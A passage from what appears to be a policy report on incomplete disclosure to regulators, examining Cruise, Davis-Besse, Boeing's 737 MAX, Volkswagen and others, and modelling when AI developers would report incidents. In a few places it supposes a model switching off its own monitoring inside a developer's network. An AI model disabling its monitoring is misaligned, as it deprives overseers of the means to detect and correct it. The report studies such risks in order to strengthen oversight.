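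### Fines and settlements

In December 2023, the utilities commission ordered Cruise to show why it should not be penalized. Under the commission's rules, omitting an essential fact counts as misleading the commission, which does not have to prove intent. The commission also objected to a blog post in which Cruise said it had "proactively shared information" with regulators, because Cruise had withheld the full account from the commission for 15 days.

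Cruise offered $75,000 to settle. The commission's judge asked why it should not pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days, and Cruise raised its offer to match. At a hearing in February 2024, the judge told the company, "You just never came out and said it," according to the law firm JNY Law's website. The commission approved the settlement in June. Claims Journal (2024) notes that $112,500 was the maximum, and that Cruise also agreed to provide additional collision reports. But the commission rejected calls for an independent investigation, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident* (2024).

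NHTSA reached its own settlement with Cruise in September 2024 through a consent order. Cruise paid $1.5 million for several incomplete crash reports, including the two that left out the dragging. For at least two years, it also had to report on its mileage, traffic violations and major software updates, and meet with the agency every quarter. Cruise had by then amended four reports on other crashes to add details, so the incomplete reporting was not limited to the dragging incident.

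In November 2024 Cruise settled a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, Cruise would avoid prosecution for three years on condition that it paid $500,000, cooperated with investigations and set up a safety compliance program. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes the charge as giving the record with intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" the investigation. Cruise accepted responsibility for the charge, which is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. The admission makes it less plausible that Cruise had no such intent, at least in the written report, although a company may accept a charge to avoid a trial.

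The three government penalties came to about $2.1 million, and Cruise reportedly paid the injured woman $8 million. The suspension cost the company much more, because it could no longer run its driverless service in its home market.

### The route back and the end of the robotaxi business

The DMV set no end date for the suspension. Before it would consider reinstatement, Cruise had to explain the cause of the crash, show that it had tested its changes, and describe new safety procedures and training. It also had to explain why it had not shared complete data at first and what it had done to prevent this from happening again. These conditions matched both grounds for the suspension, and a software update alone could satisfy only the first.

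Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide within days. In early November it recalled 950 vehicles to install software that would have kept the car still after the October impact. It cut 24 percent of its workforce in December, and 11 employees who had been involved in the briefings left.

Cruise returned to the road slowly. The utilities commission kept its passenger permit suspended after the June 2024 settlement and gave no date for restoring it, NBC Bay Area reported. In September Cruise brought cars back to two Californian cities, with people driving them to collect map data. It hoped to test up to five automated cars there with safety drivers later that fall, according to Engadget's *Cruise resumes operations in California, thankfully with human drivers*. Cruise got further in Texas, where the human monitors in some Houston test cars had moved to the passenger seat by October,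 Mathews (2024) reported in *GM's Cruise has removed humans from the driver's seat*.

In December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business and use Cruise's technology for driver assistance in its own cars. It cited the time and money needed to expand the service and growing competition, not the suspension. But no public report shows that California ever restored the driverless permits, and Cruise's loss of its main market for more than a year can only have made both problems worse.

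### Would full disclosure have avoided the suspension?

Quinn Emanuel thought the suspension was the direct result of a "self-inflicted wound" by senior staff. The timing supports this. The DMV received the full video on 13 October but let the cars keep running for another 11 days. A Cruise employee said that on 16 October a DMV official still talked about finishing with this crash before moving on to Cruise's plan for a larger fleet. If the driving fault alone had seemed intolerable, the DMV would probably have acted sooner. The consultant who warned Cruise also said the governor's office had told him or her that the DMV was furious because it believed it had not seen the whole video. This account is third-hand, but it fits what officials said in the meetings.

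NHTSA had the video the day after the crash, and on 16 October it opened an investigation into this and three other incidents involving pedestrians. That was milder than the DMV's suspension, but NHTSA had no permit to suspend, so its response is weak evidence of what a fully informed DMV would have done.

On the other hand, the safety finding did not depend on anything Cruise said. The car had dragged a woman, the same fault could have recurred in any of the 950 cars that Cruise later recalled, and Cruise's own engineers had raised the question of grounding the fleet. Under the testing rules, the DMV had to suspend immediately if safety required it. KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* also describes other recent crashes and growing public opposition. On 24 October, a colleague asked Cruise's chief legal officer what the DMV was worried about.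 He called the car's failure to recognize a person underneath it the "main concern" and put the disclosure second. A candid briefing might have led to an earlier suspension, because the DMV would have known about the fault ten days sooner.

Cruise would probably have had to stop its driverless cars for a while even if it had told the DMV about the dragging on 3 October. If it had done so but kept every car on the road, as Vogt wanted, the DMV would have had good reason to intervene. If it had also grounded the cars itself, the DMV might well have let it return after checking the software fix, which was ready by early November. Disclosure would almost certainly have spared Cruise the misrepresentation finding and most of the penalties. It would also have left the DMV with an engineering problem to check, which is much easier to resolve than doubts about the company's honesty.

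### California's new rules

The DMV rewrote its rules for automated vehicles in April 2026. The most relevant change lets it impose limits narrower than a suspension when public safety requires them. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists restrictions on fleet size, location, speed and weather. In a case like Cruise's, the DMV could keep the cars out of crowded downtown streets while engineers fixed the fault. This would reduce the danger but not remove it, since a car can hit a pedestrian anywhere.

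The rules also expand collision reporting and require data on system failures and on vehicles that get stuck. The DMV can send a company a notice demanding information about its cars' risky behavior. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue notices when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) reports that companies now need a "safety case", a document with evidence on at least 14 safety topics, to get a permit. The DMV can bring in outside experts to evaluate it.

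The DMV can still revoke a permit if it finds an "unreasonable risk" or an "imminent hazard." The rules do not define unreasonable risk, so companies cannot easily predict what will lead to a revocation. The information notices would have helped in October 2023 only once the DMV knew that information was missing. On the afternoon of 3 October, the DMV did not know that the car had moved again, so it would have had no reason to send a notice.

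## Six other cases in which regulators were told too little

Nobody knows for certain what California would have done in October 2023 if Cruise had described the dragging immediately. Some older cases have better evidence because a regulator or court later stated what the missing fact would have changed. That evidence is strongest where the law left the regulator almost no choice once it knew, as with a leaking reactor or a diesel car programmed to cheat on emissions tests, and much weaker where poor disclosure was only one of the regulator's several complaints about the company.

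### Davis-Besse: a shutdown order that stayed in draft

In August 2001, after reports of cracks at some plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission became worried about the nozzles through which control rods enter a reactor. If a nozzle broke off, hot, pressurized cooling water could escape through the hole. The commission asked operators of vulnerable reactors to inspect the nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. An inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until a refueling shutdown it had already planned for the end of March 2002.

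The company sent the commission five letters arguing that its earlier inspections were good enough. Prosecutors later alleged that engineers had falsely claimed to have completed procedures against acid corrosion and to have inspected parts of the reactor's lid that they could not inspect. Captions on some photographs falsely suggested a good view of the lid. According to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006), the company admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the commission.

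On 21 November 2001 the commission's staff circulated a draft order to shut the plant down. Eight days later the official in charge concluded that the plant could run safely until 16 February with some extra precautions. The company accepted that date, and the commission never issued the order.

Workers then found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the lid. Boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction, had leaked out and eaten through the lid's six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick remained there, and it had begun to bulge and showed signs of cracking. In *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), GAO, Congress's auditor, warned that if the lining had burst and the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted.

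The company had known since at least the spring of 2000 about large deposits of boric acid on the lid, a sign of leaking coolant. It restarted the reactor that May without removing them all, but its records indicated that it had cleaned and inspected the entire lid. Nobody reported the discrepancy. The commission found out because the postponed inspection eventually took place.

The reactor stayed shut for two years. In 2005 the commission proposed a fine of $5.45 million, which NRC (2006) called the largest in its history. Of this, $5 million was for running the reactor with a leak, and only $120,000 was for the misleading letters and $110,000 for the false cleaning records. The $28 million the company agreed to pay to defer prosecution was a more serious penalty, because prosecutors based part of it on the revenue the company had earned by delaying the inspection. David Geisen, who had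 managed engineering at the plant, received four months of home confinement, according to the Department of Justice's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008).

In its *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (2005), the NRC wrote that if it had known about the leak, it "would have taken immediate regulatory action to shut down the plant." The commission was justifying a large fine and had an incentive to blame the company, but the claim is credible because the plant's technical specifications prohibited running the reactor with any leak of that kind. Meserve, the commission's chairman, acknowledged in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (2003) that the staff could not base a shutdown order on a violation of those specifications unless they knew of a leak, so they had to argue about the probability of an accident. An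 honest letter from the company would have let them cite a violation instead.

If the letters had been honest, the reactor would have shut down a few months earlier at most. It might have shut down 21 months earlier, with less damage to the lid, if the May 2000 records had been honest and the commission had read them.

The company's silence and the commission's own failings both contributed to the delay. GAO found that the commission's inspectors had seen boric acid on the lid and clogging the plant's air monitors, but had not realized how serious this was or fully informed their colleagues. The commission considered the company a good performer and therefore inspected it less. According to GAO's consultants, the commission underestimated the risk of waiting, and even its estimate exceeded the level it normally accepted.

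The commission's inspector general went further, concluding that the staff had allowed the delay largely to spare the company money. Meserve rejected this on behalf of all the commissioners. He wrote that the relevant experts had unanimously agreed that the delay posed no significant safety concern, and that the cracks in the nozzles turned out to be about as bad as they had predicted. But nobody had predicted the hole in the lid. Meserve was also defending a decision based partly on the company's account, which the commission formally found to be false two years later.

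The commission was more cautious about another answer, from 1998, in which the plant did not disclose deficient coatings and debris that could have clogged part of the emergency cooling system. The commission wrote that it would have begun "substantial further inquiry" if it had known. Full disclosure probably leads to this most often, because a regulator that learns something worrying usually asks more questions before it closes anything.

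### Boeing: telling one part of an agency but not another

Boeing told one group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about an important change to the 737 MAX, but didn't tell another group that needed to know. The first group decides whether a new airliner is airworthy. The second, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decides how much extra training pilots need if they already fly an older version. "Level B" training takes a few hours on a computer or tablet, while "Level D" requires a full flight simulator. Boeing wanted nothing above Level B, because airlines already flying the older 737 would then save a lot of money by choosing the MAX over a rival's plane.

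The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, which made its nose pitch up during one type of extreme high-speed turn. Boeing corrected this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the nose down. In June 2015 Boeing told the training officials that MCAS could activate only in that type of turn, which a passenger flight would never normally make. Boeing then expanded MCAS to work at nearly all speeds, including those around takeoff and landing. It told the airworthiness officials about the expansion but didn't tell the training officials, who provisionally chose Level B in August 2016.

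In November 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX noticed in a simulator that MCAS was operating at low speed. The pilot messaged a colleague, "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)." The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told the two of them. In the Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), Boeing admitted that this exchange took place.

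This was a fair reply, and up to then the two men had only passed on outdated information, which a phone call to the FAA would have corrected. But a week later Boeing asked the training officials to delete a reference to MCAS from their draft report, arguing that the software operated outside normal flight. The chief technical pilot repeated the request in January 2017. The FAA agreed, and in July it published a report that required Level B and did not mention MCAS. Airlines' manuals and training materials left it out too.

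The training officials learned of the expansion only after a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Even then, the colleague, who had since become chief technical pilot, told an FAA official that he had not previously known about the expansion. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed 157 people. The United States grounded the MAX three days later.

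A federal judge later had to decide whether the victims' families counted as crime victims, which depended on whether Boeing's deception had caused the crashes. He found in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Second Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2022) that the FAA would have required Level D if it had known all the facts. Two expert witnesses supported this, and neither Boeing nor the government produced evidence against it. The FAA did require simulator training once it had them. That later decision is nearly as good as repeating the original one with the missing fact restored, although officials may well be stricter after 346 deaths.

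The judge also found that with better training the pilots would have landed safely, which is harder to prove. The government argued that the Lion Air plane had an incorrectly installed sensor and other maintenance problems, and that before the second crash the FAA had issued an emergency directive with some instructions for turning MCAS off. The judge answered that an accident can have several causes, and that Boeing employees were still misleading the FAA in the months between the crashes. An earlier flight of the same Lion Air plane had the same fault and landed safely because a third pilot on board helped the crew switch the system off. Nobody had told that crew about MCAS either, which suggests that training was not the only thing that mattered.

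Intent is also disputed. Boeing admitted to a conspiracy and has promised not to contradict that admission publicly, but in March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot who had sent the "lied to the regulators" message.

The prosecution of Boeing ended without a conviction. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed the same day to defer the case. Boeing was to pay a penalty of $243.6 million, the amount prosecutors calculated it had saved on simulator training, plus $1.77 billion to airlines and $500 million to victims' families. In May 2024 the department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud program. Boeing agreed in principle to plead guilty that July, but the judge rejected the plea deal in December, according to the Department of Justice's *United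 States v. The Boeing Company*.

The department then decided not to pursue a trial. Under the May 2025 agreement, Boeing had to pay another $243.6 million penalty and $444.5 million more to the families, and spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety. The judge dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. Fortune (2025) noted that the deal lets Boeing choose its own compliance consultant.

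Some of the families appealed, but the Fifth Circuit rejected their petitions on 31 March 2026 in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). It held that the department had not violated their right to be consulted and that the court had no power to review the merits of the dismissal. In May the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Payments from the new fund were about to begin in September, according to Ryan (2026), *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*. Each victim's estate gets an equal share, nearly $1.3 million.

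Boeing's two penalties together came to twice what it had saved on training. That would be a weak deterrent for a company that thought it would probably get away with such a deception. However, the compensation, the grounding and the damage to its reputation cost Boeing far more than the penalties.

### Volkswagen: no certificate without an explanation

A carmaker needs a new certificate from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for each model year before it can sell the cars. Volkswagen obtained these certificates for its diesel cars from the 2009 model year onward without disclosing that their software could recognize an emissions test. The software detected tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. Such software is a "defeat device" under US law, which bans it.

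Researchers at West Virginia University tested some of the cars on the road and reported in 2014 that one emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. For more than a year, Volkswagen told the EPA and California's Air Resources Board that technical problems and unusual driving conditions were to blame. It recalled about half a million cars for a software update. California then tested the updated cars and found they still polluted far too much.

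By the summer of 2015 the two agencies had made clear that they would not certify the 2016 diesels until Volkswagen could explain the results. Several employees tried to win approval without revealing the software. In August, however, one of them told California officials about the software, against supervisors' instructions, and on 3 September the company formally admitted it. According to the notice of violation the EPA issued two weeks later, Volkswagen confessed only once the certificates for its new cars were at stake. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to conspiracy and other charges and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

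The EPA could not lawfully have certified a car with a defeat device, so an application that disclosed the device would have failed in every year since 2009.

The case is also the best evidence that withholding approval can make a company disclose information. The agencies only had to say that they would not approve new diesels until they understood the test results, and did not have to prove that the software existed. Volkswagen had to explain the results or go a year without new diesels. Fines are less useful for this because an agency usually has to prove a violation before it can fine a company.

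It worked under favorable conditions, though. Outsiders had measured the pollution, so the agencies knew there was something to explain, and Volkswagen had new cars waiting for approval. The ban on further deployments in Anthropic's proposal would put similar pressure on frontier developers, because they release models often enough that a ban would hurt them. But it would put little pressure on a developer that was content to keep using a model internally.

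Volkswagen's first admission was incomplete. In November 2015 the EPA accused the company of using a defeat device in its larger, 3.0-liter diesel engines as well. Volkswagen denied this, but within three weeks it conceded that those engines had software it had not disclosed.

### Zolgensma: a drug that stayed on the market

On 24 May 2019 the FDA approved Zolgensma, a gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy. The most severe form of this inherited disease usually kills children before age two unless they receive treatment or permanent help with breathing. A single dose cost about $2.1 million, making Zolgensma the most expensive drug in the world at the time. On 28 June its maker, the Novartis subsidiary AveXis, told the FDA that somebody had manipulated some of the data in the application.

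AveXis had known about the allegations since March, more than two months before the approval. The data came from tests on mice that the company used to compare batches of the drug made in different ways. Novartis said that it wanted to finish investigating before telling the FDA, and that the timing had nothing to do with the approval. Investigating first has some merit, because an unproven accusation from a laboratory may turn out to be a misunderstanding. But the FDA was about to make a decision based on those data, and it could have waited for the result if it had known about the investigation.

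The FDA made the matter public on 6 August. It criticized AveXis for staying silent until after the approval and threatened civil or criminal penalties. Peter Marks, the official responsible for gene therapies, told reporters that the agency would probably have delayed its decision if it had known. But the manipulation did not affect the results from human trials, and the FDA remained confident that the drug should stay on the market. Novartis reported in 2020 that the agency had closed the matter without imposing penalties.

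So disclosure would have delayed the approval but probably not prevented it. This case is more awkward than the others because the delay, though procedurally right, might have meant that some infants received the drug too late to benefit fully. A company that believes in its product can easily persuade itself that the risk of delay justifies keeping quiet, and AI developers often believe that their models will save lives. But AveXis could not know in March that the problem would prove minor. The FDA has far more experience of judging that, and it can approve a drug quickly when it has to.

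Afterward Novartis promised to notify the FDA within five business days of receiving a credible allegation about the data in a pending application. Both this promise and Illinois's 72-hour deadline for reporting AI incidents remove the excuse that an internal investigation is still under way.

### Uber in London: refusals and the courts' second look

Transport for London, which licenses the city's taxi and minicab companies, refused to renew Uber's license in September 2017, saying that Uber was not "fit and proper" to hold one. It objected to how Uber checked drivers' health and criminal records, how it reported serious crimes, and how it had explained its use of Greyball. This software could show officials a false version of the app so that they could not catch drivers breaking the rules.

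TfL did not learn about either of the last two from Uber. The head of the Metropolitan Police's taxi unit had complained in April 2017 that Uber was not reporting serious offenses to the police, including an alleged sexual assault by a driver who was later accused of another. The *New York Times* had revealed Greyball the month before. Uber denied ever using the software in Britain to evade officials. TfL objected to the quality of Uber's answers, so it did not need to prove that Uber had used the software this way.

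Uber appealed and could keep operating in the meantime. By the time the case reached Westminster Magistrates' Court in June 2018, the company had new managers and now accepted that TfL had been right to refuse the license. It asked the court to judge it on its reforms, which included reporting serious crimes to the police. The chief magistrate gave it a 15-month license, on condition that it kept TfL informed of problems and sent in regular independent reviews.

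In November 2019 TfL again refused Uber a license, this time mainly over safety. A fault in Uber's systems had allowed unauthorized drivers to put their photographs on other drivers' accounts, and they had carried passengers on at least 14,000 trips without valid insurance. In September 2020 a different magistrate found that Uber was now fit and proper despite its "historical failings" and granted it an 18-month license. TfL itself issued the next license, for 30 months, in March 2022.

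It is hard to know what difference fuller disclosure would have made in 2017. TfL might still have refused the license over the driver checks alone. More likely, it would have granted a short license with conditions, as the court did a year later after Uber had admitted its mistakes and promised to report new ones. Both courts assessed Uber as it was on the day of the hearing, after months of reform under threat of losing one of its most important markets, so their decisions don't show that TfL was wrong to refuse. But they suggest that a company can regain a regulator's trust fairly quickly if it stops disputing its past failures.

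### DeepSeek in Italy: an answer that settled the matter

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, wrote to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, days after the company's chatbot had become one of the most downloaded apps in the world. It asked which personal data DeepSeek collected, where the data came from, why it needed them, what legal basis it had, and whether it stored them in China. It also asked what data DeepSeek had used to train its models. The company had 20 days to reply.

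DeepSeek replied almost at once that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante called the answer completely insufficient. On 30 January, two days after sending its questions, it ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation.

No leak was needed to reveal the omission in this case, because anyone who read the reply could see what was missing. An outright refusal is therefore less dangerous to the public than a half-truth. An official who gets no answer knows the question is still open, whereas the FAA's training officials thought they already had the answer about MCAS.

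The refusal clearly made the Garante act sooner, as most of the 20 days remained. But a complete answer might not have prevented the block, because DeepSeek stated in its privacy policy that it stored users' data in China, which is hard to reconcile with EU rules on sending personal data abroad. Candor might instead have shortened the block, as OpenAI's cooperation shortened the ChatGPT block in 2023.

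### What the missing information changed

The cases fall into four groups by their main effect on the regulator's decision.

| Main effect | Case | What the regulator did | Evidence that disclosure would have changed the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action delayed | Davis-Besse | Let the reactor run until February 2002 | Strong: the plant's specifications forbade running it with such a leak, and the commission said it would have acted at once |
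| Approval wrongly given | Boeing 737 MAX | Accepted Level B training | Strong: a court found that the FAA would have required Level D, and the FAA later required simulator training |
| Approval wrongly given | Zolgensma | Approved the drug in May 2019 | Moderate: the FDA would probably have waited, but it later left the drug on the market |
| Admission forced | Volkswagen | Withheld certificates for the 2016 diesels | Very strong: the law banned the software |
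| Sanction made harsher | Uber in London | Refused a license in 2017 | Weak: two of TfL's four reasons concerned disclosure, and a court granted a short license after reforms |
| Sanction made harsher | DeepSeek in Italy | Restricted data processing immediately | Weak: the order followed an insufficient answer, but the Garante might have acted anyway |

Some cases belong in more than one group. Volkswagen had also obtained seven years of certificates that the EPA should never have issued. Cruise fits best beside Uber, because its silence about the dragging added a second ground for a suspension it might have faced anyway.

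The strong cases all involved lies, and in each of them a specific rule or decision depended on the missing fact: whether coolant was leaking, when MCAS could activate, or whether the software could detect a test. Regulators of frontier AI mostly lack such rules. If a developer failed to mention that a model had switched off its own monitoring, an official could call this alarming but would struggle to show which decision knowing about it would have changed. Specific license conditions, such as a ban on running a model while its monitoring is off, would make an omission much easier to prove and punish.

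All these cases became known because the concealment failed or, with Zolgensma, because the company eventually came forward. A company that hid a leak and quietly repaired it would not appear in the table. The cases therefore can't show how often companies withhold important facts, how often they get away with it, or what share of incomplete reports do any harm. They probably exaggerate the harm, since investigators are more likely to look into a crash or a hole in a reactor than a harmless omission. They also make concealment look less profitable than it is, because every company in the table was caught or confessed.

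Regulators' statements about what they would have done are also open to doubt, because officials make them after seeing the damage, when they may be facing blame for it. Checks on companies that nobody suspects, such as the coming Illinois audits, could give a fairer picture of how much developers leave out.

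## How the threat of revocation affects willingness to report

A developer that reports a serious incident may give the authority a reason to revoke its permission to deploy. If it stays silent, it keeps the permission unless somebody finds out. In 1975, the FAA invited pilots to report close calls and received no reports. General Aviation News (2012) explains that pilots weren't going to admit their mistakes to an agency that could take away their licenses. Frontier developers face a similar choice whenever an authority can force a model offline because of what a report reveals, whether or not the law calls this revoking a license.

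### Why a company might confess

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, analyze when people will report their own violations. In their model, someone who has done harm can confess and pay a fixed penalty, or keep quiet and risk an inspection that leads to a larger one. People confess if the fixed penalty is no more than the larger penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. In a hypothetical case where inspectors catch one violator in ten and the fine is $10 million, a company that keeps quiet pays $1 million on average, so it will confess if the fine for confessing is $1 million or less.

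Reducing the penalty for companies that confess does not make violations more attractive, because breaking the rule still costs about $1 million on average. The authority also saves money because it doesn't have to inspect the companies that confess.

Kaplow and Shavell observed that, in practice, penalty reductions for confessing are often modest even when the chance of getting caught is low, so many violators have good reason to keep quiet. Others stay quiet because they underestimate that chance or don't know they have broken a rule. OpenAI discovered some incidents only months after they happened, so no penalty reduction could have persuaded it to report them promptly.

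### When reporting is worth the risk

The violators in this model know exactly what a confession will cost. A licensed developer doesn't, because the authority decides what to do after reading the report. The developer's choice depends on four quantities:

- V is the value of the license.
- r is the cost of handling a report, including lawyers and follow-up questions.
- q is the chance that reporting leads to revocation.
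- p is the chance that the authority discovers a concealed incident and revokes the license for it.

A developer that reports pays r for certain and loses V with probability q, so reporting costs it r + qV on average. Silence costs it pV on average. Reporting therefore pays when

r + qV < pV, which is the same as q < p − r/V.

A developer has an incentive to report an incident only if reporting is less likely than silence to lead to the loss of its license, by a margin large enough to offset the other burdens of reporting.

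If V = $1,000 million, r = $20 million and p = 0.1 (all invented numbers), silence costs $100 million on average. Reporting costs $20 million plus q times $1,000 million, so it is cheaper only if q is below 0.08. If the developer expects an even chance of revocation (q = 0.5), reporting costs $520 million and is cheaper than silence only if p exceeds 0.52. The authority would then have to discover and punish more than half of all concealed incidents, which would be hard for a small office.

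Punishing concealment more heavily is difficult when revocation is already the heaviest penalty, because a developer can lose its license only once. The authority instead has to raise the chance of discovery (p) or lower the chance of revocation after an honest report (q). An additional fine for concealment would have to be enormous to make much difference. With p still at 0.1, adding the $3 million maximum fine in New York and Illinois would raise the highest q at which reporting pays from 0.08 to 0.0803. To make reporting pay at q = 0.5, the fine would have to exceed $4.2 billion. Only a company with worldwide turnover above $140 billion could receive a fine that large under the EU's cap of 3 percent of turnover.

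Automatic revocation after every serious report would be worse still. Reporting would then cost $1,020 million, which is more than the license is worth, so silence would cost less even if discovery were certain. If the penalty for an honest report were instead a temporary suspension that cost the developer $70 million, reporting would cost at most $90 million, which is less than the $100 million average cost of silence. This is a strong argument for reserving revocation mainly for developers that conceal incidents or refuse to fix them.

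The cost of handling a report matters more to small developers, because their licenses are worth less. If a license is worth $100 million and staying silent carries a 10% chance of losing it, silence costs $10 million on average. A developer that would have to spend $20 million on a report then has a financial incentive not to file one. Allowing a short first notice helps by making it cheaper to report.

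Outsiders are more likely to discover some incidents than others. A company attacked by an AI agent may notice, as Hugging Face did, but outsiders are unlikely to notice when a model turns off its own monitoring inside the developer's network. Developers therefore have the most reason to hide internal failures, which may be the earliest warnings an authority could get.

The formula is only a rough guide to how companies behave. It leaves out conscience, and the lawsuits and bad press that can follow whether or not a developer reports. It treats a developer as a single person, although the manager who decides to keep quiet may have left by the time anyone finds out. The developer also has to guess p and q, so an authority that is lenient in practice gains little if developers expect it to be harsh.

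### What an authority can infer from silence

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that a company's silence can reveal the information it is withholding. Suppose ten developers each have one model, and the models have different safety scores from 1 to 10. Each developer can prove its score or keep it private, and the regulator assumes that each silent developer has the average score of the silent group. If all ten stay silent, the regulator assumes a score of 5.5, so the developers with scores of 6 to 10 reveal theirs. The average among the rest is now 3, so the developers with scores of 4 and 5 reveal theirs too. This continues until only the developer with the worst score is silent, and the regulator can infer that score.

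The argument holds only if developers can easily prove their scores and the regulator knows that they have scores to show. It therefore works well for a compulsory safety test, because a developer that refuses to show its result probably has a bad one.

An official can't conclude from a developer's silence that it is hiding an incident, because most silent developers may have nothing to report. Suppose that 10 out of 100 developers have a serious incident in some quarter and that five of them report it. Of the 95 that say nothing, 90 had no incident. An official who accused one of the 95 at random would be wrong about 19 times out of 20, so the five with unreported incidents can safely hide among the rest.

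An authority can partly fix this by making every developer sign a regular statement, even if it only says that no reportable incident occurred. A developer with something to hide would then have to lie, which is easier to punish than silence. In a version of Kaplow and Shavell's model where everybody has to file a report, the authority should most often inspect people who report no harm, and least often those who confess to the worst acts. The first recommendation is good advice for AI, but the second isn't, because an authority still needs to examine a dangerous model after the developer has been honest about it.

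Low numbers of reports can mislead an authority even when people do report. After a strike in 1981, the US government fired three-quarters of its air traffic controllers, and the FAA repeatedly cited a falling number of near-collision reports as evidence that flying was still safe. A consumer group then obtained the raw reports from three of the agency's nine regions and found many that had never reached its database. The FAA raised its count for 1983 from 286 to 475 and for 1984 from 299 to 589, according to *Aviation Safety* (Moore, 1987), a report for Congress. Near-collisions had risen steadily since the strike.

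Pilots had filed the missing reports, but the FAA had recorded only those its inspectors had investigated. In 1985 it began logging each report as soon as it arrived. An AI agency should do the same, especially if it has too few staff to investigate every report quickly.

A high count of incident reports is also an unreliable sign of danger. Moore notes that pilots reported more near-collisions in 1985 than in 1984, yet 1985 had the second-lowest number of midair collisions in two decades. An authority that ranks AI developers only by how many incidents they report will punish those that look hardest for incidents.

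### Leniency for prompt reports

Since 1995, the EPA's Audit Policy has reduced fines for companies that disclose their own violations. The fines have two parts, one based on the seriousness of the violation and one that recovers what the company gained from it. A company can avoid the part based on seriousness if it finds the violation through its own systematic checks, discloses it within 21 days, corrects it within 60 days and takes steps to prevent another. If it meets the other conditions but found the violation some other way, the EPA can still reduce that part by 75 percent. The policy does not cover repeated violations or those that may cause serious harm.

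A company that looks for its own violations creates records that a court can later force it to hand over, so it may prefer not to look. AI developers face the same problem with their monitoring logs. The policy gives companies a reason to look anyway by making its discount depend on systematic checks.

It is much less clear that the discount leads companies to report serious violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) examined 137 cases from 1994 to 1999 in which companies had used the policy, covering about 3,400 violations. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5 percent of these, compared with 17 percent of the violations that the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. In one case, the telephone company GTE reported 511 failures to notify authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid. Missing paperwork can be dangerous if it hides a large store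 of toxic chemicals, so the paper also compared the fines before any discount. These also suggested that the self-reported violations were fairly minor.

Kaplow and Shavell's model predicts roughly this. A company that saved millions by not installing pollution controls still has to give up that money when it confesses, so the discount may be too small to persuade it to confess. The EPA also excluded violations that caused serious harm, which kept some of the worst cases out of the sample.

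A regulator may still learn something useful about a company from its decision to report its own violations. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) studied 19,986 facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, of which 688 had disclosed violations under the Audit Policy. It compared each disclosing facility with others in the same industry that had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement over the previous two years. After disclosing, facilities had 20 percent fewer abnormal releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from ruptured tanks, than the comparison group. Regulators also inspected them 17 percent less often.

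The reduction in releases came mainly from facilities with clean records, where releases fell by 23 percent. At facilities with recent violations, they fell by 7 percent, which could easily have been due to chance. Regulators did not noticeably reduce their inspections of those facilities. Toffel and Short (2011), in the published version of *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, concluded that regulators had been right to go easier on companies that disclosed.

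That conclusion is reasonable, but the study does not show that disclosing made the facilities safer. A conscientious new manager might confess to old violations and also repair the tanks. The facilities also reported their own releases, so a plant that hid violations could have hidden spills too. And the study followed companies after they had confessed, so it cannot show how many others the discount failed to persuade.

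Companies also have to believe that reporting will earn them a lower penalty. The EPA's Audit Policy is a guideline rather than an enforceable promise, and a former EPA attorney told Toffel and Short that the agency tended to treat disclosures as a "red flag" calling for more scrutiny. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on the company's own disclosures, so AI developers may also conclude that disclosure invites scrutiny. A legislature could make leniency more credible by writing it into the reporting law, with a deadline and a list of exceptions.

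### Confidential reporting in aviation

Another remedy is to have one body receive the reports and a different one punish violations. American aviation adopted this approach after a TWA airliner crashed in Virginia in December 1974, killing 92 people. United Airlines had earlier warned its own pilots about a close call, but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

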